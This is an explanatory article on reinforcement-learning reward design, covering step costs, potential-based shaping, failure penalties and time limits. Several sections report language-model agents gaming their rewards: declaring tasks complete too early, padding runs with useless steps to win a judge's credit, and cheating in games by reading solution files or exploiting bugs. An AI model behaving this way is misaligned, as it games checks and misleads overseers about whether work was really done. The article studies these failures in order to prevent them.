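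Applying the penalty only to successful attempts removes this problem, since all failures again receive the same score. But in groups where every attempt succeeds, speed is the only difference the model can learn from.

### A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds

Normann and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on a small language model with 4 billion parameters. The agent started with an ordinary account on a simulated Linux machine and had to gain root access, which gives full control of it. During training, a run ended when the agent succeeded or after 20 rounds. If the agent replied without calling a tool, the software prompted it to continue, so the agent could not end a run by giving up.

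All four rewards in the comparison gave 1 for success and −1 for failure, with a small penalty for invalid tool calls. Three of them added one or both of these bonuses, which only successful runs could earn:

- The round bonus was 1 − H/20, where H is the round in which the agent gained root access.
- The cost bonus was 0.1 × (1 − C/540), where C is the time in seconds that the model and its tools took, with a cap on the time counted for each call.

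The table gives success rates on machines the researchers kept out of training, with 100 runs for each trained version. The middle columns show the version they selected for each reward, and the last column shows the model after 1,000 training steps.

| Reward | Selected version, within 5 rounds | Selected version, within 20 rounds | Step 1,000, within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
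| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With cost bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus on its own made the agent faster, as intended. But by step 1,000, agents trained with it succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 83% for agents trained without it. When both rewards also included the cost bonus, the success rates were 79% with the round bonus and 87% without it. The agent trained with only the round bonus had fallen back to about the model's success rate before reinforcement learning, which was 76%.

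Each 8-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error with 100 runs per version is 10 to 11 points. Pooling the two comparisons gives 77% with the round bonus and 85% without it, a difference just outside the margin of error for the pooled runs. These margins cover only chance variation among the runs of a trained model. Normann and colleagues describe one training run for each reward, and a second could have turned out differently.

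They tentatively suggest that the round bonus taught the agent a shortcut. Both agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before looking for evidence that the machine was vulnerable to them. This can work on machines like those in training, but on an unfamiliar machine the agent has to look first. An agent can also try several attacks in one round, so guessing doesn't necessarily use many rounds. The explanation fits their finding that success on the training machines stayed high under all four rewards while success on the unseen machines fell.

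Every success earned more than every failure, but an agent can still gain by risking failure to finish sooner. With the round bonus, an agent that always succeeds in round 15 averages 1.25, and one that finishes in round 5 gets the same average if it succeeds only 82% of the time. With the cost bonus, finishing in 100 seconds instead of 300 offsets a drop in success rate of only about 2 percentage points.

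Much of this difference comes from the weights, because the round bonus could add almost 1 point and the cost bonus at most 0.1. Normann and colleagues didn't test other weights, so we can't tell from the comparison whether seconds are a better unit than rounds, or whether a round bonus one-tenth the size would have done any harm.

### Declaring the task complete too soon

An agent can learn to stop early even without a step penalty. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes agents that see screenshots of simulated app screens, click icons to move between pages, and can declare the task complete. In the multi-turn training, the stated reward is 1 for reaching the target page and 0 otherwise, with no step penalty or discounting.

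Early in training, one agent began to declare tasks complete too soon or too often. Its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The paper graphs this but doesn't report how often the agent stopped early.

The stated reward doesn't explain why stopping on the wrong page was advantageous. An agent that does this earns 0, the same as one that runs out of turns, so it has no reason to continue but also gains nothing by stopping. *GUI Exploration Lab* attributes the behavior to two features of the training: the reward depended mainly on the output of the last turn, and a task normally had to end with the agent declaring it complete.

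The agent may have received credit for the form of its last action, regardless of which page it was on. A separate reward that the project used to train single actions has this kind of loophole. An agent that declares completion automatically earns the point for clicking in the right place, and it earns the point for matching intent if its explanation mentions the "target page". The paper doesn't say whether the multi-turn training used these points.

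The researchers fixed the problem by training the agent mostly on clicks, with fewer chances to declare completion. Output length then stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. In a later test on 1,569 examples from real interfaces, the agent correctly declared completion in 221 of 230 cases. The published results don't include how often it wrongly declared completion in the other 1,339.

A step cost would have given the agent a reason to stop early. The table gives the estimated break-even step cost, at which attempting the task and declaring completion on the first turn would earn the same expected reward. The estimate uses the trained agent's success rates in an unseen part of the environment. It assumes that the limit is 12 turns, that a successful agent takes the shortest route and then declares completion, and that a failing agent uses every turn.

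| Clicks to the target | Success rate | Charge per turn above which giving up is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 26.3% | 0.030 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.006 |
| 7 | 2.9% | 0.003 |

A penalty of 0.01 per turn would therefore be harmless when the target is three clicks away, but when it is five clicks away, the agent would do better to give up immediately. For an untrained agent, giving up would become the better choice at an even lower penalty.

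### Padding a run with useless steps

Agents can also learn to take more steps than they need. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained language models to fix software bugs and do other command-line work. The agent first writes a plan with several stages, such as reproducing a bug and checking the fix. The training system then decides whether each stage met its goal, partly by running code and partly by asking another language model to judge.

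The agents learned to get credit from the judge for steps that achieved nothing. For example, if a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could run the same test several times without changing the program. Agents also printed preset messages and repeated commands that only read files.

Wang and colleagues' training method averaged over the steps in a stage, so making a stage longer didn't in itself give it more weight. The useless steps raised an agent's reward only when they led the judge to accept the stage as complete.

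To stop this, the researchers penalised certain useless steps, including running the same command three times in a row, commands that only wait, commands that print fixed text, and turns before the final one that had no tool call. The table shows the reward for a single step under their formula.

| Step | Run fails its final tests | Run passes its final tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, stage judged incomplete | −1.2 | 0.5 |
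| Ordinary step, stage judged complete | −0.8 | 1.5 |
| Penalised step, stage judged complete | −1 | −1 |

These rewards applied only when none of the attempts in a group passed, or when at least 75% did. In other groups, every step received 1 or −1 depending on the final result.

In a successful run, a useless step scores 2.5 points less than an ordinary step in the same stage. The penalty is much weaker in a failed run, where a useless step that persuades the judge that its stage is complete scores −1, compared with −1.2 for an honest step in a stage judged incomplete. An agent that failed every attempt could therefore still gain by padding, although its useful steps in the padded stage would gain more.

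In practice, the penalty seems to have been enough. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it, keeping everything else the same, and tested both versions on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The original model solved 44.0%, the version trained with the penalty solved 56.0%, and the version trained without it solved 49.4%, which is less than half the improvement.

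The version trained without the penalty made 18.7% more tool calls than the version trained with it. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the original model, while the version trained with the penalty almost never repeated commands. The penalty targets repetition, so that drop is unsurprising, but the share of bugs solved, a separate measure, also improved. The comparison is controlled, but Wang and colleagues report only one pair of training runs.

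Like the anti-loop penalties in Pokémon Red, and unlike a flat charge per step, this one leaves useful steps free.

### Asking an agent to win quickly

Designers can also put time pressure into an agent's instructions without changing its reward. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested whether such pressure leads models to cheat. They placed opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a bug in the game's code or a file containing the solution, and automatically recorded when a model used one.

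In one experiment, five models played the word-guessing game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle under three levels of pressure. Each model played each game ten times at each level.

| Level | What the instructions said |
|---|---|
| Low | Win the game |
| High | Win in few turns, with rewards for winning and punishment for losing or making mistakes |
| Existential | The same, plus a warning that another model will replace a model that loses or plays too slowly |

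The level of pressure had little effect on how often the models cheated, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under higher pressure. In the same set of games, telling the models not to cheat lowered the rate for all five, though not to zero, so the test could detect the effect of instructions.

The request to win quickly always appears with promised rewards and threatened punishments, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. One of these pressures could have increased cheating while another reduced it. Testing the request alone would require two sets of instructions that differ only in whether they ask for a quick win. That test would still measure how trained models respond to a request, whereas a step cost changes what a model learns.

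The instructions also made cheating the fastest way to win. They told models that looking through files did not count as a game turn, so a model could search them for the solution and then win Wordle with a single guess. The GPU programs similarly moved their work to where the timer didn't record it, but here the designers had explicitly exempted the search.

A limit on turns may have had more effect than a request for speed. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, and most models cheated more as the game got harder. But the same happened in the other two games, which the researchers made harder by adding disks or shuffling the tiles more, so the models may have been responding to a lower chance of winning rather than to the limit itself. In one published example from the tile puzzle, a model noted that it had eight turns left and considered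 using a bug that let it swap neighbouring tiles.

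## Reward designs that discourage both looping and quitting

A fixed penalty per step discourages looping but encourages quitting, so raising it can replace one failure with the other. Designers can avoid this by rewarding progress in a way that earns loops nothing, penalizing failure or unfinished work, or treating success and speed as separate goals.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

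Many positive circuits come from an extra reward for progress. In an example from Murphy, a soccer-playing agent earns reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. The agent that rode a bicycle in circles had a similar reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that aren't potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which might rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

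F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, a trip from A to B to C and back to A earns Φ(B) − Φ(A), then Φ(C) − Φ(B), then Φ(A) − Φ(C). These add up to zero. With discounting, each potential still enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so over n steps the extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, so every policy's return changes by the same amount, −Φ(first state), and the ranking of policies stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that no other kind of added reward is safe in every task, so a designer who uses another kind has to know something more about the task.

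In a task that can end, the potential of the last state matters. Suppose the maze's exit is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the potential rises by 0.2 per square, from 0 at the start to 1.8 next to the exit. An agent that stands next to the exit until the time limit keeps 1.8, which is more than the exit is worth. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, so that the last step cancels the shaping reward the agent has collected. Stepping into the exit then earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which is still better than losing the full 1.8 by running out of time.

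*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same rule to time limits. This is correct if the learner treats a time-out as a real ending, but not if it treats the time-out as an interruption, because its estimate of the next state's value then already includes the repayment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a system learns the potentials from data, the designer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly.

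Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. But in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, it also gives all runs that miss the goal the same return, however close they came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore drops this rule, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

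The guarantee also covers only total discounted reward, so individual rewards can still appear to encourage stalling or quitting. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch a coffee, and breaking a decoration ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has the coffee receives a shaping reward of 0.1 for each step without progress and 1.0 for breaking a decoration. After n idle steps, its discounted total is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and breaking a decoration then adds 0.9ⁿ. The total is 1 for any n, and also for waiting forever, so the shaping favors neither stalling nor quitting. However, an agent early in training has seen only the individual rewards, and may break decorations for a while before it learns that finishing the task earns more.

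Shaping can also penalise real progress. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with positive potentials, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ/γ receives a negative reward. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, shaping penalises any gain below about 0.5.

The main limitation of potential-based shaping is that it preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, even when that ranking is wrong. If the agent can keep scoring by going in circles, as in CoastRunners, circling is still its best strategy after shaping. Shaping also can't create an incentive to reach the goal, so the original reward has to provide one.

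### A step cost with its final charge put back

A step cost is closely related to the simplest potential, which is zero in final states and the same value k in all other states. Each step before the last then adds γk − k to the reward, which is a step cost of (1 − γ)k. The last step adds 0 − k, a final penalty of k. The table uses k = 1 and γ = 0.99, which gives a step cost of 0.01.

| Episode ends at | Discounted step costs | Discounted final charge | Total |
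|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | −0.02 | −0.98 | −1 |
| Step 10 | −0.09 | −0.91 | −1 |
| Step 100 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The total is the same in every row, so the two charges together don't change the agent's preferences. An ordinary step cost leaves out the final charge, which makes the agent hurry to the exit but also makes the pit attractive.

A designer can keep the final penalty for the pit and remove it for the exit. Every failed run then totals −1, whether it ends early, late or never, so the agent gains nothing by quitting. A run that reaches the exit at step n totals −1 + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, so the agent gains by reaching the exit sooner. This total is the same as a discounted reward of 1 for the exit, shifted down by 1.

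This works only if the designer can recognise every ending that counts as a failure. It also makes falling into the pit exactly as good as wandering forever. If the fall does real damage, the designer must add a further penalty for falling, and an agent that often falls may then prefer to stand still.

If the final charge applies however an episode ends, the step cost affects only exploration, as described earlier. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that, for a learner that stores its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting those values at the potentials.

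### Why loop-neutral rewards must be differences

Chen, Qin and colleagues (*ViStep-RL*, 2026) prove that rewarding changes in a progress score is the only way to make loops worthless. They trained agents to answer questions by looking through a series of images and storing what they found. A program checked which subgoals the agent had backed with evidence, and the progress score was roughly the share that passed, from 0 to 1.

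Chen and colleagues consider undiscounted rewards that depend only on the scores before and after a step. They call such a reward loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of scores that ends where it began. They prove that a reward is loop-neutral exactly when it equals h(new score) − h(old score) for some function h.

Differences of this form sum to zero around any loop, as with potentials. Conversely, suppose the rewards around every loop total zero, and let h(x) be the reward for going from a score of 0 to a score of x. Going from 0 to x and back totals zero, so the return earns −h(x). The loop from 0 to a, then to b, then back to 0 therefore earns h(a), plus the reward for going from a to b, minus h(b). Since this total must also be zero, the reward for going from a to b is h(b) − h(a).

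Of the rewards the theorem excludes, only those that give an agent a net gain for completing a loop encourage circling. A step cost isn't loop-neutral, but it discourages loops because an agent whose score stays the same loses reward.

One such reward gives the agent its current score at every step. Suppose there are ten subgoals, including the final answer, and 32 steps. An agent that verifies nine subgoals on the first step and never answers collects 0.9 × 32 = 28.8, while an agent that progresses steadily and finishes on the last step collects 16.5. If the reward is instead the change in score, the first agent collects 0.9 and the second collects 1. The comparison under the original reward is a little unfair, because the agent that never answers works much faster early on. But if answering ended the episode, an equally fast agent that answered right away would still collect less under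 that reward than one that never answered.

Chen and colleagues compared the three rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter model with each one, from the same starting point and with the same budget. All three also penalized errors.

| Reward for progress | 500 test tasks completed | 200 further tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| Current score at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
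| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |

On the 500 tasks, the gap between the two progress rewards was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6 that accounts for variation among tasks but not among training runs. The case for rewarding changes over giving no progress reward is weaker. The agent trained without a progress reward completed fewer tasks but verified a larger share of the individual subgoals (54.1% against 51.8%).

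### Progress scores from an unreliable judge

Chen and colleagues had a program that could check progress, but Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used language models, which make mistakes. They asked a model which of two consecutive states was better for the task, and trained a scoring function on the answers. They then compared an agent rewarded with the score at every step with one rewarded with the change in score.

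If a model's outputs about two states contradict each other, the scoring function tends to give both states the same score. The change in score between them is then close to zero, so an agent rewarded for that change gets no misleading signal. But the score itself may still be high, and an agent that receives a high score at every step can gain by staying where it is.

In grid worlds with keys and locked doors, rewarding the change in score worked better than rewarding the score itself in most comparisons. With the weaker language models, every method failed in the two worlds with locked doors. Asking the same question several times helped. In a simulated test where only 60% of rankings were correct, asking about each pair ten times brought the agent close to the best possible return.

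Lin and colleagues say that a step penalty was essential, because agents otherwise hacked both rewards, but that its size was hard to choose. Rewarding the change in score gives agents nothing for staying put but doesn't penalise wandering much, which may be why it still needed a time penalty.

Several flat penalties were tested in a world with one locked door, with three training runs for each. When the reward was the score itself, many of the penalties stopped the agent from learning the task. When the reward was the change in score, learning was much less sensitive to the penalty, and it also worked well with a common discount factor of 0.99 instead of a flat penalty. The scores came from correct rankings, so the test doesn't show how a judge's errors alter the penalty needed.

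### How large a failure penalty must be

If quitting is the danger, the most direct remedy is to penalise failure. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, work out how large the penalty has to be. They assume that nothing happens by chance. From some states, the safe ones, the agent can avoid failure forever. From all others it fails within T steps, whatever it does. They prove that a finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe, and that a larger one does no harm. A sufficient penalty is

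p = (U + D/γ − V) / γᵀ

- U is the highest reward per step available outside the safe states, added up with discounting until failure.
- D is the most that a step out of the safe states can earn, minus the least that a step within them can earn.
- V is the value of the worst safe state.

Dividing the penalty by γᵀ offsets the discounting over the delay before it arrives. If a mistake earns an agent a reward of 1 but leads to a crash T steps later, the crash penalty has to exceed 1/γᵀ to outweigh the gain.

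| Steps until the crash | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 37,649 | 2.7 | 1.11 |

A step cost lowers V, which raises the penalty needed. If a step cost of c is the only reward and the agent might never find the exit, the formula reduces to γc/(1 − γ), which is the saving calculated earlier for ending an episode. This result does not depend on the delay T because the agent keeps incurring the step cost until it fails.

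Raising γ therefore makes distant crashes count for more, but it can also lower the value of safe states. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, up to five seconds away. If it drives off the edge, it gains 1 point per second while falling and breaks after one second. If discounting shrinks rewards to 37% of their value in 0.2 seconds, the penalty for breaking has to exceed 59 to make staying on the shelf the better choice. If rewards take one second to shrink that much, a penalty of about 4.4 is enough, but at ten seconds the required penalty rises again to 5.4.

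The other rewards can affect the required penalty even more. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. Any penalty above zero worked when the only reward was 1 for holding the right position, but the penalty had to be at least 136 when the satellite lost 1 point per step for moving fast and further points for using its thruster.

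Their proofs assume that the agent knows the exact value of every state, and they leave open whether the result holds for neural networks. In practice, a huge penalty can make the agent explore poorly. They expect penalties to make the outcome worse if no policy can rule out failure. A failure penalty also does not discourage stalling, and it makes stalling more attractive if there is no time penalty.

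### Charging for unfinished work

A time limit can make stalling worthwhile even when every second is penalised. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated pedestrians to reach their goals while using little energy. In a typical case, a pedestrian uses 2.23 joules per second per kilogram of body weight even when standing still, and a further 1.26v² when walking at v metres per second. The most efficient speed is about 1.33 metres per second, which uses 3.35 joules per kilogram for each metre walked. Standing still for the full 20 seconds of an episode uses 44.6 joules per kilogram. A pedestrian more than about 13 metres from its goal therefore uses less energy by standing still than by walking there.

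Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered making the episodes longer, but that slows training. Instead, they charged each unfinished pedestrian for the distance it still had to go, in one of two ways:

- The first version assumes that the pedestrian would walk the rest at the most efficient speed. A pedestrian can then gain by stopping in front of a crowd, because the charge assumes a clear path.
- The other version uses the pedestrian's own average speed towards its goal. Someone who has hardly moved would then face an enormous charge, and someone who has moved away would receive a reward, so the researchers set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second.

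The researchers tested the penalties on a crowd crossing a circle. All the pedestrians first learned to walk to their goals under a different reward, then switched to one based on energy, with γ = 0.99. Without a penalty for unfinished work, they went back to standing still, even when reaching the goal earned a bonus. With the penalty based on average speed, some still reached their goals, but far fewer than with the full reward. With the penalty based on the most efficient speed, they moved slowly towards their goals and exploited the low penalty at the end.

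Discounting explains much of this. At the start of a 200-step episode, discounting shrinks a penalty at the end to 13% of its size. When the researchers removed discounting by setting γ to 1, the pedestrians did as well without the final penalty as they had with the full reward.

The full reward also gave pedestrians 3.35 (2√(2.23 × 1.26)) for each metre they moved closer to their goals, which exactly offsets the energy used per metre at the most efficient speed. Walking straight to the goal at that speed therefore earns zero, and any other speed or direction earns less, whatever the discount factor. With this term included, the penalty for unfinished work made less difference. Without the penalty, pedestrians used less energy in a corridor but more when they had to squeeze through a narrow gap.

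In the maze, a similar penalty can remove the incentive to quit. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the agent can't avoid step costs by falling into the pit. A step cost that applies to all 100 steps has no effect, as shown earlier, but the designer can exempt steps spent at the exit. With a penalty of 0.01 for each step spent elsewhere, an agent that reaches the exit in ten steps loses 0.10, and one that falls into the pit loses 1.00 because the penalties continue there. The simulation doesn't have to run the idle steps, since the code can subtract the remaining penalties when the agent falls.

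With this rule and a 60-second limit, the wolf would get −7 for hitting the rock immediately and −6 for catching nothing, so hunting would never be worse than crashing. However, an agent that earns more than 0.01 per step by circling would still do better to stay away from the exit if there were no other reward for reaching it.

### Success first, time second

All these penalties treat failure as equivalent to some amount of time, but sometimes no amount is right. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) point out that standard shortest-path planning assumes the goal is reachable from every state, which rules out dead ends such as the crash of an aeroplane that has flown into a storm. They define three classes of planning problem that allow dead ends under increasingly weak assumptions.

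An undiscounted step cost handles dead ends badly. If step costs continue forever in a dead end, any policy that might end up there has an infinite expected cost, so a policy with a 1% risk scores no better than one with a 99% risk. If the dead end terminates the episode, the step costs stop, so failing early incurs little penalty. If the designer gives dead ends a finite penalty, they have to choose its size, which determines how many extra steps are worth taking to reduce the risk of failure.

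A designer who cares about success above all can have the planner first find the policies most likely to reach the goal and then pick the fastest of them. The first stage can use an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, because the expected return is then the probability of success. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses an equivalent cost to identify dead ends, which are states from which no policy can reach the goal.

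The table compares three invented routes through a maze whose exit is worth 1.

| Route | Chance of success | Average steps | Return at step cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 200 | 0.99 − 200c |
| Ordinary | 98% | 20 | 0.98 − 20c |
| Risky | 60% | 10 | 0.60 − 10c |

Putting success first always selects the careful route. A step cost c selects it only if c is below 0.01/180, or about 0.00006. If the careful route took 20,000 steps, c would have to be more than 100 times smaller. A small enough step cost may work in any one maze, but no fixed step cost puts success first in every maze.

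The ordering also handles quitting sensibly. In a true dead end, every action has zero chance of success, so the tie-breaker favours stopping at once. Before that point, saving steps can't make up for a lower chance of success. A step cost, by contrast, gives an agent that hasn't learned the way the same reason to give up as one that is trapped. However, a strict ordering may require thousands of extra steps for a tiny gain in safety, which few designers would want.

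A time budget can require a mix of safe and fast behaviour that no step cost reliably produces. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps and always succeeds, a short one takes 10 steps and succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent may use 15 steps on average. The best policy is to choose between the routes at random with equal probability, which succeeds 90% of the time. If success earns a reward of 1, an agent with a step cost below 0.02 always takes the safe route, and one with a step cost above 0.02 always takes the short one. At exactly 0.02 both routes have the same return, so training could settle on either, or on any mixture.

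Massiani and colleagues make the same argument about failure penalties when the designer permits some risk. In their example, the best permitted policy is optimal only at a penalty of exactly 10, and at that penalty a policy that always fails scores equally well. If no risk is permitted, any large enough penalty enforces the constraint. But they also cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which ordinary penalty methods met the safety constraints and outperformed algorithms built to handle constraints separately.
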